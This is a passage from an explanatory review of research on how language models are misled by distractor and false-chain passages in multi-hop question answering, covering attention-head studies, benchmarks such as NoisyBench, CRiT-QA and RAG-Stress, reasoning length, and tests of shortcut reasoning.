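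| Irrelevant | The water is warm. | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Random | Calculator. | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

According to these exponents, "Munich" has about half as much effect on a model ten times larger, but "Calculator" has 1.65 times as much. A second family of models, Pythia, showed the same pattern.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at rejecting text that conflicts with what they know. Only copying matters when the added text is a random word such as "Calculator", because the word makes no claim that a model could reject. The researchers didn't look inside the models to test this explanation.

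They describe the largest models as twice as prone to copying random words, which could give the impression that these models make more mistakes. But the rise in a word's logit is only part of the picture, because larger models also start with a stronger preference for the right answer. The next table shows how far the right answer was ahead of the wrong word after the researchers added the text:

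| Added text | Lead of the right answer, smallest model | Lead, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Related | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random | 5.54 | 8.24 |

The largest model did better than the smallest in every case. "Calculator" gained more from appearing in the prompt, but was even further behind "Berlin". With counterfactual text, only the largest of the seven models preferred the right answer on average.

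These are old base models, without chatbot training. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied 26 models, including newer ones, and measured how likely they were to repeat a whole sentence from the prompt. In the four families where they compared sizes, this tendency also weakened as the models got larger. But they used only meaningful sentences, so their results can't show whether the tendency to repeat random words still grows with size.

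Resistance to counterfactual text may not help much against false chains. A large model can reject "Munich" as the capital of Germany because it learned the correct answer in training. It learned nothing about Maple Leaf Arena, which GPT-4 invented, so it has to compare the paragraphs with the question.

Entrainment seems to depend on a small share of a model's attention heads, the units that pick out earlier text and copy information from it. Niu and colleagues reduced the effect by switching some of these heads off, and argued that different kinds of question mostly involve different heads. Later work found more overlap. Liu and Chu identified a shared set, 2–4% of all heads, that reduced entrainment across many kinds of question when switched off. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for the heads involved in each of 19 kinds of word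 relation and repeatedly found many of the same ones.

### Intrusion heads

Entrainment explains why a word from the prompt becomes more likely, but irrelevant text can also lower the logit of the right answer. In one example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), putting "Computers are useful" before the sentence about Germany's capital lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Putting "The capital of France is Paris" there instead raises it by 1.8, perhaps because it shows the model what kind of answer to give.

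To find the heads involved, the researchers ran five open models with and without irrelevant text. They gave each head an intrusion score:

- intrusion score = average of A × max(0, G₁ − G₂)

A is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text when the model is about to answer. G₁ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit without that text, and G₂ is its contribution with the text. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the right answer's logit when the text is present. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

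These heads normally attend to the question and to a marker at the start of the prompt. When irrelevant text is present, they shift some attention to it and make words like "computers" more likely. They also pass on less support for "Berlin" from the question, but they don't directly suppress it. A gold passage similarly loses attention when hard distractors compete with it.

In some models, the attention heads' direct support for the answer fell only slightly. Across a selected group of 20 heads, the drop was 2.95 in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but only 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B. This measure includes only what the heads add directly to the answer's logit, so it could miss effects that pass through later parts of the model.

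A stronger test is to block the heads and see whether the answers improve. Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads in each of four models, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that were important for finding useful evidence. They then stopped the chosen heads from attending to the supplied context when the model was about to produce each token of its answer. The heads could still attend to the question. The researchers measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored:

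- recovery = (accuracy with blocking − accuracy with distractors) / (accuracy without distractors − accuracy with distractors)

Blocking recovered an average of 57% of the loss across two sets of arithmetic problems, HotpotQA, and a set of medical questions. Blocking the top 20 heads, including some that also find useful evidence, recovered only 31%. The 57% may be slightly too high, because the main results show 63.3% recovery on the medical questions while a more detailed table shows 45.3%. The lower figure would make the average 52%.

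The HotpotQA results are uneven. The researchers gave the models the two gold paragraphs and then added four or eight others. These are the percentages of exact answers:

| Model | Gold only | Four added | Four added, heads blocked | Eight added | Eight added, heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 | 44 | 18 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 | 42 | 24 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 | 46 | 22 | 52 |
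| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 | 36 | 18 | 38 |

With eight added paragraphs, blocking the heads recovered more than half of the loss in every model. With four, it made little difference and slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score. When the heads were blocked, all four models did better with eight added paragraphs than with four, which is odd because they had more irrelevant text. Kukreja and colleagues don't explain this. All the scores without blocking are multiples of 2%, which suggests there may have been as few as 50 questions, so chance could account for some of the unevenness.

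The researchers also argue that intrusion heads differ from entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads were among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had published for questions about capitals. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would have no heads in common about half the time. The positions of the heads are more convincing. Of the 20 intrusion heads, 17 were in the last third of the model's layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

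Blocking intrusion heads requires no extra training, but it can't separate useful text from irrelevant text. In another test, the researchers put an irrelevant sentence and a useful one in the same prompt and blocked the heads from attending to either. The right answer became less likely in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

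## Do stronger models and longer reasoning resist misleading passages?

Stronger models usually resist misleading passages better than weaker ones, but every model researchers tested in 2026 still followed some of these passages. Longer reasoning is a less dependable defence. It helps when a careful search of the text can settle the question, but seems to help much less when sources conflict or the question has no answer.

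The most alarming results for strong models come from NoisyBench, a set of eleven tests to which Lee and colleagues added distractors. The details make some of these results hard to trust.

### NoisyBench's question-answering tests

Three of the eleven tests involve answering questions from passages. They are MuSiQue, MultihopRAG and *SealQA*, whose questions come with noisy search results. All seven models were reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. These are their scores on MuSiQue:

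| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard distractors | Loss with hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 49.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 20.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 | 51.9 |

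Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best score without distractors, but with them it lost almost as many points as the three small models with the lowest scores. Random documents lowered its score by only 2.3 points, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the larger drop.

The scores are not F1. They are pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. Lee and colleagues set k to eight for tests that don't specify a number, which presumably includes MuSiQue, and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged whether the answers were right. If a model has the same chance p of success at every attempt, then:

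- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success at each attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34 |
| 10% | 57 |
| 25% | 90 |
| 50% | 99.6 |

This measure is lenient, because a model could go from being right half the time to a quarter of the time and lose only 10 points. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still have a wide gap between occasional and consistent success on elementary tasks, which involved no misleading passages. Each model had four attempts at each of four versions of a task. The five best models always got at least one of the sixteen attempts right, but got all sixteen right on only 85.8% of the tasks on average.

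Gemini-2.5-Pro's score of 37.4 is worse than it looks, because with k set to eight, it means that all eight attempts would typically fail on nearly two thirds of the questions.

### What the hard distractors say

Lee and colleagues write in their main text that a language model generated NoisyBench's hard distractors. According to their appendix, this is true except for the three question-answering tests, where they used the distractors that already came with the questions. Those distractors are closer to HotpotQA's ordinary ones than to the paragraphs about Road Blaster.

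Such text appears in one published failure, where the question is which city is the highest in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The correct answer is Fort Davis, Texas. Passages about Lake Superior, a mountain in Nevada, a town in New York and the former capitals of Tennessee surround the gold evidence, and none of them contradicts it.

The text supplied with one SealQA question, by contrast, does contain a contradiction. The question asks who holds the record for the most Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. The text includes a comment that Taylor Swift has the most wins of any person, with four, and a later list that credits the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five. A reader can resolve the contradiction by noticing that the list counts engineers as well as performers. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the distractors contradict the gold evidence.

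If contradictions were the main danger, SealQA should have been the hardest of the three tests for Gemini-2.5-Pro. It was by far the easiest. These are the points that each model lost with hard distractors:

| Model | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.9 | 51.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.5 | 46.0 | 5.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.7 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.8 | 6.7 | 19.0 |
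| Qwen3-30B | 52.8 | 37.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8 | 46.8 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 47.0 | 14.9 |

On MultihopRAG, five models lost 37 points or more, while gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 lost fewer than 7. A difference in ability seems unlikely to explain this split, because the models with large losses include both Gemini-2.5-Pro and an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran only gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 through an outside hosting company, Together AI. They used Google's service for Gemini and their own machines for the rest. An accidental difference in the prompts or settings could produce a split like this.

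Another reason for suspicion is that Lee and colleagues report different untreated scores for Qwen3-30B as the baseline for their experiments with training methods. There the model scores 46.5 on MuSiQue with hard distractors instead of 22.2, and 61.0 on MultihopRAG instead of 28.0. With those scores, it would have lost 28.5 points on MuSiQue and only 4 on MultihopRAG, much like gpt-oss-120b. They don't explain the difference.

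The Gemini results may still be right, but they are too unreliable to support the claim that the strongest models are as easy to mislead as the weakest.

The effect of size is clearer within one family of models. Lee and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors generally hurt larger versions less. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the versions with 14 and 32 billion did almost equally well.

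Even that pattern doesn't hold across model families. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to solve four-step logic problems with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, solved every problem with 128. But the accuracy of another reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65% with 64 rules, and some models without reasoning training did better. Irrelevant rules are a mild kind of distractor, since they don't lead to a competing answer.

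### Longer answers, lower accuracy

Reasoning models can write out more reasoning when a question is hard. Lee and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with worse performance on questions with misleading passages, although in principle a model could use the extra words to check whether Road Blaster really is a Bally Midway game.

Models answered each question five times. The researchers ranked the five answers by length and compared accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest. On MuSiQue, longer answers were more accurate without distractors but less accurate with hard distractors. Longer answers were also less accurate with hard distractors on the other three tests in this part of the study.

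The researchers sensibly sorted the answers by length separately for each question, so every length group contains an answer to every question. If they had pooled all the answers, a link between length and error could have come entirely from hard questions, which tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong.

But the method can't show that length causes the errors. The model chose how long to reason, and whatever made it go on longer may also have made it go wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at questions with distractors:

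| | Attempts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the evidence at once, answers in 500 words | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Gets sidetracked, answers in 2,000 words | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The long answers are much less accurate. Suppose the researchers stop every attempt at 500 words. The 40 sidetracked attempts then have to guess, and perhaps 10 guess correctly, so total accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The extra reasoning helps in this example, even though the long answers are less accurate, since only the sidetracked attempts use it.

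Two other findings from Lee and colleagues fit this account. Models wrote more and were less accurate when the distractors resembled the question more closely, but they did not write more when the distractors were longer. Similar text seems to give a model more to check, and a model with more to check seems more likely to end up wrong.

The Dell question suggests that longer reasoning can also hurt. The model correctly identified Texas, went through the irrelevant passages, and wrote that Fort Davis was perhaps the highest city. It then considered Fort Stockton and settled on Austin because Dell has its headquarters there. It would have been correct if it had stopped at Fort Davis, though one example can't show how often this happens.

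### Setting the amount of reasoning

To test whether reasoning length itself matters, researchers have to set it rather than let the model choose. Lee and colleagues instead ran every model with adjustable reasoning at its highest setting. Other researchers have varied the length, with mixed results.

More reasoning clearly helped in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), where models had to find a particular sequence in a long text. Every model's accuracy dropped sharply at low or no reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 became more accurate with more tokens, but its score on the versions with a harder search never reached its score on the basic version. When models failed, they had not found the sequence at all, and they got even its first word right in 0% of those cases.

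More reasoning made less difference in *SealQA*. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 and earlier o-series models did not reliably improve with more reasoning, and often levelled off or declined early. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5 with search tools scored only 43.2% at its best setting.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) suggests why, though it studied a different problem. The researchers told models how much to reason, at five levels from a direct answer to long deliberation. When a question couldn't be settled from the information given, models recognised this 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% of the time with the longest reasoning. On questions that did have an answer, accuracy stayed within about two points of the 83.7% that models scored when answering directly. More deliberation apparently gave the models more chances to reason their way to an answer that the evidence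 didn't support.

The results of these experiments are consistent with each other if the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the type of question. In PredicateLongBench, the sequence is in the text, so a model that keeps searching can find it. But longer reasoning can't supply missing evidence or show which of two conflicting sources is reliable. If so, it should help with a false chain that doesn't contradict the gold paragraphs, since careful comparison rules the chain out, but none of these experiments tested that.

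Distractors can also shorten a model's reasoning, as *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes. One of its set-ups placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a problem. The researchers chose the plays so that models could easily recognise them as irrelevant and wouldn't spend effort on them. The passages in MuSiQue are much harder to dismiss, which may be why they lengthened reasoning instead.

### Invented facts and false chains in CRiT-QA

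NoisyBench's question-answering tests use real text, so a model may already know some of the answers. In CRiT-QA, Yun and colleagues avoided this by inventing the facts before they added false chains. To do so, they had a language model rewrite each step of a MuSiQue question as a subject, a relation and an object. One of their questions is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. Its two steps would look like this, with made-up names to show the changes:

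| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Real facts | Orion Pictures distributed *UHF* | Mike Medavoy founded Orion Pictures |
| Invented facts | Larkfield Films distributed *UHF* | Dana Orwell founded Larkfield Films |
| False chain from the first step | Brightwater Labs restored *UHF* | Paul Renn managed Brightwater Labs |
| False chain from the second step | Larkfield Films distributed *UHF* | Iris Holt audited Larkfield Films |

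The question stays the same, but the right answer is now Dana Orwell. Each wrong answer has the same type as the right one, here a person, so a model can't succeed by picking the only person in the text.

The earlier scores for Gemini-2.5-Pro come from a comparison that also included a much smaller model. These are the F1 scores for both:

| What the model received | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
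|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 73.99 | 47.36 |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 62.02 | 31.18 |
| The same, with false chains added | 57.33 | 25.20 |
| Question only | 1.74 | 1.27 |

The false chains lowered F1 by 4.7 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the invented facts lowered it by 12.0 and 16.2 points. In relative terms, the false chains reduced the stronger model's score by 8% and the weaker model's by 19%, as one would expect if stronger models resist them better.

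The last row shows that the models couldn't guess the invented answers, but not how many of the original answers they remembered. If Gemini-2.5-Pro knew who founded Orion Pictures, it could have answered that question without reading anything, which it couldn't do once the facts were invented. Part of the 12-point loss may therefore reflect an original score inflated by memory, rather than difficulty in setting memories aside.

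The figure of 57.33 is also uncertain. Yun and colleagues' main results give Gemini-2.5-Pro an F1 of 53.89 on what should be the same test, while Qwen2.5-7B has the same score in both places. A breakdown by number of steps favours the lower figure, because none of its three scores for Gemini is as high as 57.33:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.91 | 21.05 | 10.18 |
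| GPT-3.5 | 44.82 | 40.18 | 26.24 |
| GPT-4o | 52.78 | 47.87 | 36.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.82 | 49.47 | 36.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 55.56 | 55.03 | 46.48 |

If Gemini's final score were 53.89, its drop from the false chains would be 8.1 points instead of 4.7, which is still smaller than its drop from the invented facts.

The number of steps rises with the number of false chains, so the breakdown can't show whether more false chains do more harm. Scores by number of steps for prompts without false chains would have separated the two effects, but Yun and colleagues don't report them.

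Newer models did not always do better on CRiT-QA. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored higher than GPT-3.5 on MuSiQue (63.6 to 55.3) but lower on CRiT-QA (37.5 to 40.5). The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on both.

### The newest models tested

Most tests of misleading passages cover models that are at least a year old. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models, including GPT-5.6, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

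Zhou and colleagues used a simpler test than a false chain. They took a passage that gives the right answer and changed that answer to a wrong one of the same type. In one example, the passage pointed to the video game series Uncharted instead of Tomb Raider. The changed passage replaced the original, so the prompt no longer contained the right answer. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, and measured how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

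They also compared two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with it. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the changed fact in the passage:

| Model | Soft instruction | Strict instruction |
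|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| HY4-Preview | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.2% | 22.6% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Average of four search agents | 37.6% | 48.0% |

The strong models switched much less often than the small ones. Slight differences between individual models mean little, because each model has its own set of eligible questions and the researchers report no margins of error for these rates.

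The strict column is a doubtful measure of weakness, because a model that answers "Uncharted" after being told to trust the document is following instructions. The soft column is fairer, and there the seven strong models still switched in about 10% of cases on average. Letting them rely on their own knowledge did not lower their scores when the passages were accurate, since they scored about 90% with either instruction.

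The search agents, which are models trained by trial and error to look things up and use what they find, did worst of all. This could be because their training teaches them to trust documents, but they differ from the other models in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the training is the cause.

Across all fifteen systems with the strict instruction, HotpotQA questions produced more switching than TriviaQA questions (36.6% against 32.9%). The researchers suggest that one false fact in the middle of a chain can make a wrong line of reasoning look coherent, which would resemble the effect of a false bridge entity. They didn't test this separately.

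*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) compared the effects of false and irrelevant text, using multiple-choice questions about 2,135 public companies. The researchers made each misleading passage by taking one company's Wikipedia summary and putting another company's name in it. These passages harmed the performance of the six models, which included three sizes of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, more than irrelevant information did. Larger models were generally more resistant, though still vulnerable. They didn't always score higher, even on the basic questions. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-5 mini, and the researchers found no error that would explain it.

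In both tests, a strong model can rely on what it remembers, but it would have no such knowledge to use against a false chain about an obscure or invented game. The closest evidence for newer models is the REALHOP result mentioned earlier, in which three 2026 models averaged 87.8% accuracy on the questions of Bhuiya and colleagues.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 with misleading passages, so it is unknown how well those models resist false chains. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help build and screen their questions, but tested only six open models and switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. Kelly and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Carbon, but not with misleading passages.

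### Why the studies disagree

The reported harm ranges from almost nothing to half of a model's score:

| Study | Added or changed text | Right evidence still there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhuiya and colleagues | False chains in place of ordinary distractors | Yes | GPT-4 lost 7 to 14 points of F1 |
| Yun and colleagues | False chains, after inventing the facts | Yes | Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 5 or 8 points of F1 |
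| Lee and colleagues | MuSiQue's own distractors | Yes | Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 50 points of pass@k |
| Wang and colleagues | One true passage about something else | Yes | Six open models chose the wrong answer in 0.9% of cases |
| Wang and colleagues | One false passage | Yes | The same models chose the wrong answer in 21.0% of cases |
| Zhou and colleagues | A false fact in place of the right one | No | GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer in 8% or 20% of cases |

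Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report how often a model gave one particular wrong answer to questions it could already answer. Their measure leaves out every other kind of mistake and the questions on which a model is weakest. A drop in F1 or pass@k includes both.

Yun and colleagues added their false chains after the invented facts had already lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 12 points. The chains might have lowered it more if they had come first, because questions the model already got wrong couldn't reduce the score again. Their false chains also change the relation at each step, as from "distributed" to "restored", which gives an attentive reader an extra clue. In the Spy Hunter example, both chains use the same relation and only the company differs.

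Researchers can also increase the harm by choosing the worst distractors. *Adaptive Distraction* uses an automated search to find additions that mislead models without changing the question or its answer. These additions lowered performance by more than 45% on average across four tests. Like AddSent, the method deliberately looks for models' weaknesses, so the typical distractor returned by a search tool would do less harm.

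These differences still don't explain the gap between Gemini-2.5-Pro's two results, which both come from MuSiQue questions. Passages that weren't written to mislead the model lowered its score by 50 points on a lenient measure, while false chains written for that purpose lowered it by at most 8. Even the invented facts and the false chains together lowered its F1 by only about 20 points. Longer prompts could account for some of the gap, but the random documents in NoisyBench barely affected this model. Until someone repeats the NoisyBench experiment, the losses of 13 and 21 points for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are probably a better guide to how MuSiQue's distractors affect a strong model.

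## Does the drop show that models answer from surface cues?

The drop in F1 does not by itself show that models answer from surface cues. It shows that fake paragraphs changed some of a model's answers, but other mistakes could cause the same drop. To tell these possible causes apart, researchers have asked models about each step separately, removed part of the evidence, and rebuilt questions so that shortcuts no longer work.

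### From a lower score to a claim about reasoning

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that LLMs avoid the multi-hop reasoning that HotpotQA is supposed to test, though in subtler ways than older models did. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that combined the two gold paragraphs and checked every detail of the question would give the same answer with or without the fakes.
2. The fakes changed many answers.
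3. So on those questions, the model did not combine the paragraphs and check every detail.
4. So it was answering from cues, such as a name of the right type near words from the question.

Step 3 follows as long as the questions still have one right answer. Step 4 doesn't follow, because a model can go wrong in other ways. These are five possible explanations for a wrong answer like "Jonathan Fields":

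| Explanation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Surface cues | The model picks a name that appears near "2003 remake" without working out which game the question means. |
| Guessing between chains | It finds both games and both remakes, can't tell which game fits, and picks one. |
| Overlooking a detail | It looks for a vehicular combat game from 1983, misses "Bally Midway", and correctly finds who remade Road Blaster. |
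| Memory | Its earlier answer, "Adam Dawes", came from training, and the fakes led it to use the text instead. |
| Ambiguity | The question has two defensible answers. (The Spy Hunter question doesn't, but the one about the Lewiston arena might.) |

A model that overlooks "Bally Midway" still takes both steps and connects them properly, but it drops one of the conditions. Bhuiya and colleagues describe LLMs as "blinded by nuance", which fits this mistake better than it fits word matching.

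Simple word matching is the least likely of these explanations, since AddDoc did not lower the LLMs' average scores. There is better evidence for a subtler kind of cue. In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked models to identify a missing entity from a chain of relations to other entities. They designed the relations to suggest a wrong answer by association. GPT-4 got only 62% right, and the researchers' analysis suggested that these associations were a cause. So associations could mislead a strong 2024 model when researchers built the question around them, but this result doesn't show how often associations caused the losses on HotpotQA.

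The main experiment could have provided more evidence, because its prompt made the models write out their sub-questions and answers. The first sub-answer would often show where a model departed from the correct chain of reasoning, but Bhuiya and colleagues report only scores for the final answers.

### Asking about each step separately

In a separate test without fake paragraphs, Bhuiya and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B 1,000 HotpotQA questions and also asked it the sub-questions that Tang and colleagues had prepared. The model's F1 was 42.7 on the whole questions, 74.3 on the first sub-questions and 69.3 on the second. Counting any F1 above 0.5 as right gives this breakdown:

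| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| At least one step wrong | 10.7% | 22.9% |

In 10.7% of cases, the model got the final answer right while failing at least one step, which suggests that it took a shortcut. These cases make up about a fifth of its right answers, compared with nearly half for some older models trained on HotpotQA.

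The opposite failure, where the model could answer both sub-questions but not the whole question, was more than twice as common, occurring in 25% of cases. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a persistent problem called the compositionality gap. It also cites evidence that a model can retrieve the right bridge entity internally and then fail to use it in its later layers.

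The table also shows that Llama-2-13B got 62% of the whole questions right when it could do both steps, compared with 32% when it failed at least one. Such a gap would be unlikely if the model relied entirely on shortcuts, although it may also arise because some questions are easier in every respect.

These percentages are rough because a correct answer in a long sentence can score below the 0.5 cut-off. Some of the 25% may therefore be correct but wordy answers, and some of the steps counted as failed may have been answered correctly.

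Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cofca*, ran the same kind of test on stronger models. They wrote 300 two-step questions about Wikipedia passages in which they had changed the names and facts, so the models could not answer from memory. These are percentages of all the questions, with exact match as the standard:

| Model | Right, both steps right | Right, a step wrong | Wrong, both steps right |
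|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 | 36.3 | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| o1-preview | 45.2 | 8.9 | 9.8 |

More than half of GPT-3.5's right answers involved a failed step, but only 18% of GPT-4's and 16% of o1-preview's did. Exact-match scoring probably inflates all three shares, because it counts a sub-answer as wrong if it has one extra word. Wu and colleagues also read 20 of GPT-4's right answers to four-step questions and found that about four of them relied on wrong sub-answers.

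A model can also fail because it never finds one of the facts. Zhang (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested five LLMs with the evidence placed at different positions among 18 documents. Accuracy fell to the level expected for the piece of evidence in the worst position, and the distance between the pieces mattered little. A model that misses the paragraph about Spy Hunter in this way has only Road Blaster left to follow. Models that reasoned at length before answering did about as well with the extra documents as with the gold evidence alone, so they had little trouble finding or combining the facts.

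### Removing a gold paragraph

If a question really needs two paragraphs, a model should fail when one is missing. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) based a test on this idea in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. They call it disconnected reasoning, or DiRe, when a model answers without connecting the paragraphs, as it could with the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father.

For a question with two gold paragraphs, the test works like this:

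1. Remove one gold paragraph and ask the question.
2. Put it back, remove the other, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model was more confident in, and score it.

The model never receives both paragraphs at once, so it can't score points by connecting them. XLNet, a language model trained on HotpotQA, scored an F1 of 71.9 when given all the paragraphs. Disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the paragraphs, could account for all but 17.5 of those points.

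Bhuiya and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on questions from this test with the bridging paragraph missing. The model scored 44.2, compared with 68.7 on a set with complete evidence. They conclude that LLMs readily use HotpotQA's shortcuts without being trained on it.

The two scores don't show how much the missing paragraph mattered, because the sets contain different examples (5,000 incomplete and 4,174 complete). The score of 68.7 on the complete set is also oddly high. The same model had scored 50.8 on HotpotQA with a similar prompt, and from that score the drop would be about 7 points instead of 24.5.

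Memory could explain much of the score of 44.2. In *DRAGIN* (2024), the chat version of Llama-2-13B scored an F1 of 31.0 on HotpotQA with no passages. The prompt and sample were different, so subtracting one score from the other would be misleading, but the model knew or could guess many of the answers. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalises a model that fills in the missing fact from memory and connects it correctly.

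Models rely less on memory when the passages contain all the evidence. When Wu and colleagues changed the names and key phrases in 300 HotpotQA passages, GPT-4's F1 fell from 78.6 to 70.5 and o1-preview's from 86.9 to 78.4. Some of that loss may come from errors in the rewriting, as with the invented facts in CRiT-QA.

Memorized facts are also a weak explanation for the drop under false chains. A model that has memorized who made Highway Pursuit should be less likely to answer Jonathan Fields. Memorization can add to the drop only if the false chains make the model stop relying on those facts, which is possible because its instructions were to use only the paragraphs.

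### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

REALHOP, from September 2026, includes a similar removal test for current models. Tao and colleagues first ask a question with the full text. They then remove the evidence for one step at a time and ask again. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) covers only the questions that the model got right with the full text:

- score for a question = removals that make the answer wrong / all removals tried
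- BNR = average of these scores

Suppose a model answers four questions:

| Question | Full text | Without step 1 | Without step 2 | Without step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | right | – | 1/2 |
| B | right | right | right | – | 0/2 |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3/3 |
| D | wrong | – | – | – | not counted |

BNR is (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 50%. Dividing the four harmful removals by all seven removals would give 57%, because question C has more steps. Averaging by question keeps longer chains from counting for more.

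Removing any text could lower a model's accuracy, so Tao and colleagues also removed a similar amount of background text as a control. If accuracy falls when they remove evidence but not when they remove background, the loss comes from the missing evidence.

They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on five sets of questions. The averages for the three models were:

| Questions | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, background removed | Accuracy, evidence for one step removed | BNR |
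|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Bhuiya and colleagues, two fakes | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

(2WikiMultiHopQA is another set of questions about Wikipedia, and FalseCoTQA adds false chains to existing questions, here from MuSiQue.)

On HotpotQA, the three models still gave the right answer after about five out of six removals, and their BNRs were nearly the same (15.6% to 17.2%). So current models rarely need both paragraphs to answer these questions, and a high score on them is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

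A model that can answer with one of the two paragraphs missing may still use both when it has them. If the Spy Hunter question, without its fakes, loses the paragraph about Spy Hunter, the text still describes a remake by Adam Dawes, and a sensible reader would probably answer "Adam Dawes" for lack of an alternative. If the paragraph about the remake is missing instead, the model needs memory or another passage to name Dawes. The answer survives in both cases, but neither case shows how the model reads the complete text. Tao and colleagues make the same point about BNR, which measures whether an answer survives, not how the model reached it.

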